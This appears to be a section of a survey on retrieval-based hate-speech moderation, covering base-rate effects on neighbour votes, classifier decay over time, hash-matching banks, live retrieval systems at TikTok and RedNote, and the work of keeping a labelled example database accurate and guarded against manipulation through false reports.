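A nearest-neighbour vote takes on the proportions of its database. Suppose half of the stored posts are hateful, and so are 19 of the 20 nearest neighbours of a new post. If hateful posts on the platform resemble those in the database, and benign posts do too, then

live odds = neighbour odds × (live ratio of hateful to benign) / (database ratio of hateful to benign).

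If 1% of the platform's posts are hateful, the odds that the post is hateful are 19 × (1/99) / 1 = 0.19, a probability of 16%. A vote of 12 to 8 for "hateful" gives a probability of only 1.5%. More than 99% of the neighbours would have to be hateful for the probability to exceed 50%, and 20 neighbours are too few to measure a share that precisely.

A team could try to restore the natural proportions by adding benign posts, but 1,000 hateful examples would need 99,000 benign ones. If the team stored 99,000 random posts as "benign" without checking them, it would mislabel about 990 hateful posts. A new hateful post would then have about as many hateful neighbours labelled "benign" as labelled "hateful".

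Setting a minimum similarity is a safeguard that takes fewer resources. If stored examples can vote only when they closely resemble the new post, a holiday photograph gets no votes instead of 20 weak ones.

Retrieved examples don't always help, even with a more sophisticated system. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that retrieved examples improved two systems on posts from the social network Bluesky, but lowered AUC from 80% to 70% in one test on OLID, the collection of offensive tweets.

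### Training on earlier posts and testing on later ones

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an Italian BERT model on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, most of them about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each. The table shows the first and last months. The false-positive rate, the share of benign tweets that the model wrongly flagged, can be calculated from the other figures.

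| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test tweets that are hateful | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 21.8% |
| Recall | 53.5% | 70.7% |
| False-positive rate | About 17% | About 24% |
| F1 for the hateful class | 55.7% | 33.0% |

The fall in the share of hateful tweets is enough to explain the whole 23-point drop in F1, without any decay in the classifier. If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed at their September values and only that share had changed, F1 in February would have been about 32%. Florio and colleagues suspect that the share fell partly because the annotators' guidelines used examples from earlier years, so the labelling may have changed as well.

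A comparison on the same test tweets gives better evidence of a time effect. A model trained on about 10,000 tweets from the five preceding months had a macro-F1 of 67.9 on the February test tweets, compared with 58.7 for the model trained on the 11,000 older tweets. Training on both sets gave 66.7, so adding the older tweets did not help. Some of the gain may come from learning the lower base rate and the newer annotators' habits.

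In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) kept the share of abusive posts the same in the training and test sets, which avoided the base-rate problem. They split five datasets once at random and once by date, and fine-tuned BERT-type models on each split. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Split by date |
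|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Pereira-Kohatsu (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The loss is small over days or months and reaches 10 to 17 points over two to three years. The Chinese dataset is an exception, perhaps because it covers only sexism. Time probably doesn't explain all of the largest loss, since a random split of the Waseem and Hovy tweets also helps models by putting the few accounts that wrote most of the abuse in both the training and test data.

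Models prompted without further training also seem to decay, but for GPT-4o the change in base rate again accounts for most of the decline. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for the hateful class fell from 76 to 60, while the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of a model that labelled every post benign. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years and that its false-positive rate rose only from 31% to 36%.

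The same study also tested new vocabulary directly by replacing a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its answer for 9% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. Replacing the word with an ordinary synonym might have changed some answers too.

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022 and tested how well a model trained on recent tweets classified older ones. The model, trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023, had a macro-F1 of 88 on the 2022 tweets and 58 on those from 2013. GPT-5, with no training on Persian hate-speech labels, fell by about the same amount, from 91 to 60, so the older tweets seem to be harder for any model. A model trained on all ten years scored 64 on 2013 and 77 on 2015, compared with 58 and 65 for the model trained on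 recent tweets. Training data from the same years as the test tweets therefore added about 6 to 12 points, much less than the 30-point drop.

A few hundred new labels can recover some of the lost performance. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on earlier comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. Updating it with 800 selected examples raised recall for toxic comments from 84.5% to 87.8%, and accuracy from 81.5% to 83.3%. The researchers report that selected examples worked better than random ones, but the comparison is unreliable because their figures imply that half of the test comments were toxic for one method and a third for the other.

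*PersonaHate* (2026) also uses fine-tuning to handle newer topics, such as hate about pandemic masks. None of these studies updated a database instead of updating the model, so they can't show whether retrieval would have slowed the decay. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) comes closer with a system that searches the web for new Chinese slang, but the system retrieves the meanings of terms rather than labelled examples.

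### Banks of known content

Large platforms already compare uploads with stored examples, but mainly to find copies. In December 2022, Meta (2022) announced a free tool called Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which identifies copies of known images and videos so that a platform can act on all of them at once. Such tools store a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from each file. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, share a database of hashes for terrorist content. Meta also builds machine-learning models to help enforce its rules, as it describes in *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

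A hash designed for matching changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. If the bank contains a meme that compares the people of Northby to snails, the system should find a smaller copy of it. It would probably miss a new meme with a different snail and caption, even though a good encoder could give the two memes similar embeddings.

The stored label is also more likely to be right for a copy than for a merely similar item, which may be a benign confounder. A copy has the same content, so the old decision usually still applies unless someone has posted it to report or condemn it. A matching system takes no action when nothing matches, whereas the plain vote used in RGCL always finds neighbours and gives an answer.

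Copy matching can still spread a mistake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a cartoon from Colombia that showed police officers beating someone. Meta removed it 16 months after a user posted it, because it correctly matched a picture that should not have been in a bank of content that broke the rules on dangerous organisations. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an advocacy group, understood the bank to store previously identified content, not to detect new examples.

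In its decision, the Oversight Board called for a way to remove wrong entries quickly, and for an automatic review of any entry whose removals are often overturned on appeal. It also criticised Meta for not measuring the banks' accuracy separately for each policy. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether matching works as well for hate speech as for terrorist content.

### Retrieval in live moderation

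There seems to be no published field trial of a nearest-neighbour classifier for hate speech. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test, in which a system for harmful video trends was tried on the live TikTok platform. The paper doesn't report whether any of the trends involved hate.

When a trend appears, moderators or a clustering program choose "seed" videos. The system scores each new video by its highest similarity to any seed and acts on videos that score above a set threshold. It uses no benign examples and no voting. TikTok trained the encoder on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, using a contrastive loss similar in purpose to RGCL's.

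In a live check of three trends, retrieval found 478 of 486 videos and the existing classifier found 7. Across the platform, adding retrieval increased the number of moderation actions by 10%. These are the best available signs that retrieval can work in practice, but the researchers don't report what share of the live actions were mistakes.

The offline comparison also has a familiar flaw, which is that the retrieval system used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds while the classifier had no examples from any of the trends. Retrieval reached an AUC of 99.6% and the classifier 85.3%, but the test didn't include a classifier head refitted on the seeds.

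Retrieval was clearly faster, letting TikTok respond to a trend within one day, compared with an average of five days for a new version of the classifier. Refitting a head takes seconds, so most of those five days are presumably spent on data collection, testing and release. A company might be able to shorten those steps for a small head too.

In a two-week live trial described in *MatchLM2Lite* (2026), a new model that detects reused content, not hate speech, reduced views of reproduced videos on a short-video platform by 2.5%.

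*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote. Its method is closer to the vote in RGCL. CaseLaw turns each post into a structured summary with quoted evidence, finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and counts their labels. Each case has its own minimum similarity, and the system sends a post to a human reviewer if no case meets its minimum.

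Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on a benchmark, rather than in a field trial, using 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. When a policy change gave 10,000 of the posts new labels, they adapted the system by editing its library. They report that it outperformed fine-tuned and prompted models under both policies, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% for individual risk levels.

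They call the method "training-free", but the term applies only to later policy changes. The model that writes the summaries was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, and the team uses labelled posts to set each case's threshold. If a policy change affected the same share of the library as of the test posts, about 8,000 cases would need new labels, and someone would first have to find them.

### Keeping a database accurate

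Finding examples is a large part of the work. At HateDay's average rate, a team would have to read about 14,000 random tweets to find 100 hateful ones. Searching user reports and posts that a classifier has already flagged is much quicker, but the database will then contain mostly the kinds of hate that users already report and the old classifier detects.

Human review has the same problem of scale. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public detectors would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English is 5.1 million a day. If moderators reviewed 1% of tweets, they would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries.

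Annotators also disagree, especially about indirect hate. ParsHate measured agreement among its three annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit, and only 0.43 when it relied on a cultural or historical reference. A database could record this disagreement instead of storing the majority's answer as certain. For example, the vote of a post that two of three annotators call hateful could count for a third as much as that of a post all three call hateful.

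Correct labels can become outdated. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", which went from a word for ham to a political insult in Britain. Old benign posts about gammon would then count toward allowing new insults. In such cases, the team running the classifier has to delete or relabel old examples as well as add recent ones.

Mei and colleagues suggested separate databases for different cultures in the RGCL paper, but didn't test the idea. HateDay gives it some support. Religious hate makes up 41% of hateful tweets in India, and political hate makes up 66% of those in German. For Nigerian tweets, a locally trained classifier had an average precision of 31%, compared with 9% for Perspective. But a separate database needs enough local examples. The Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000, so finding 500 by random sampling would mean reading more than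 300,000 tweets.

A platform that fills its database from user reports also has to expect manipulation. A coordinated group could report harmless posts until moderators store some of them as hateful, or try to have hateful posts stored as benign. A few planted entries would affect only similar posts, so overall accuracy might hardly change. The platform could record who added each entry, require a second person to approve it, and check which entries cause the most decisions that users later overturn.
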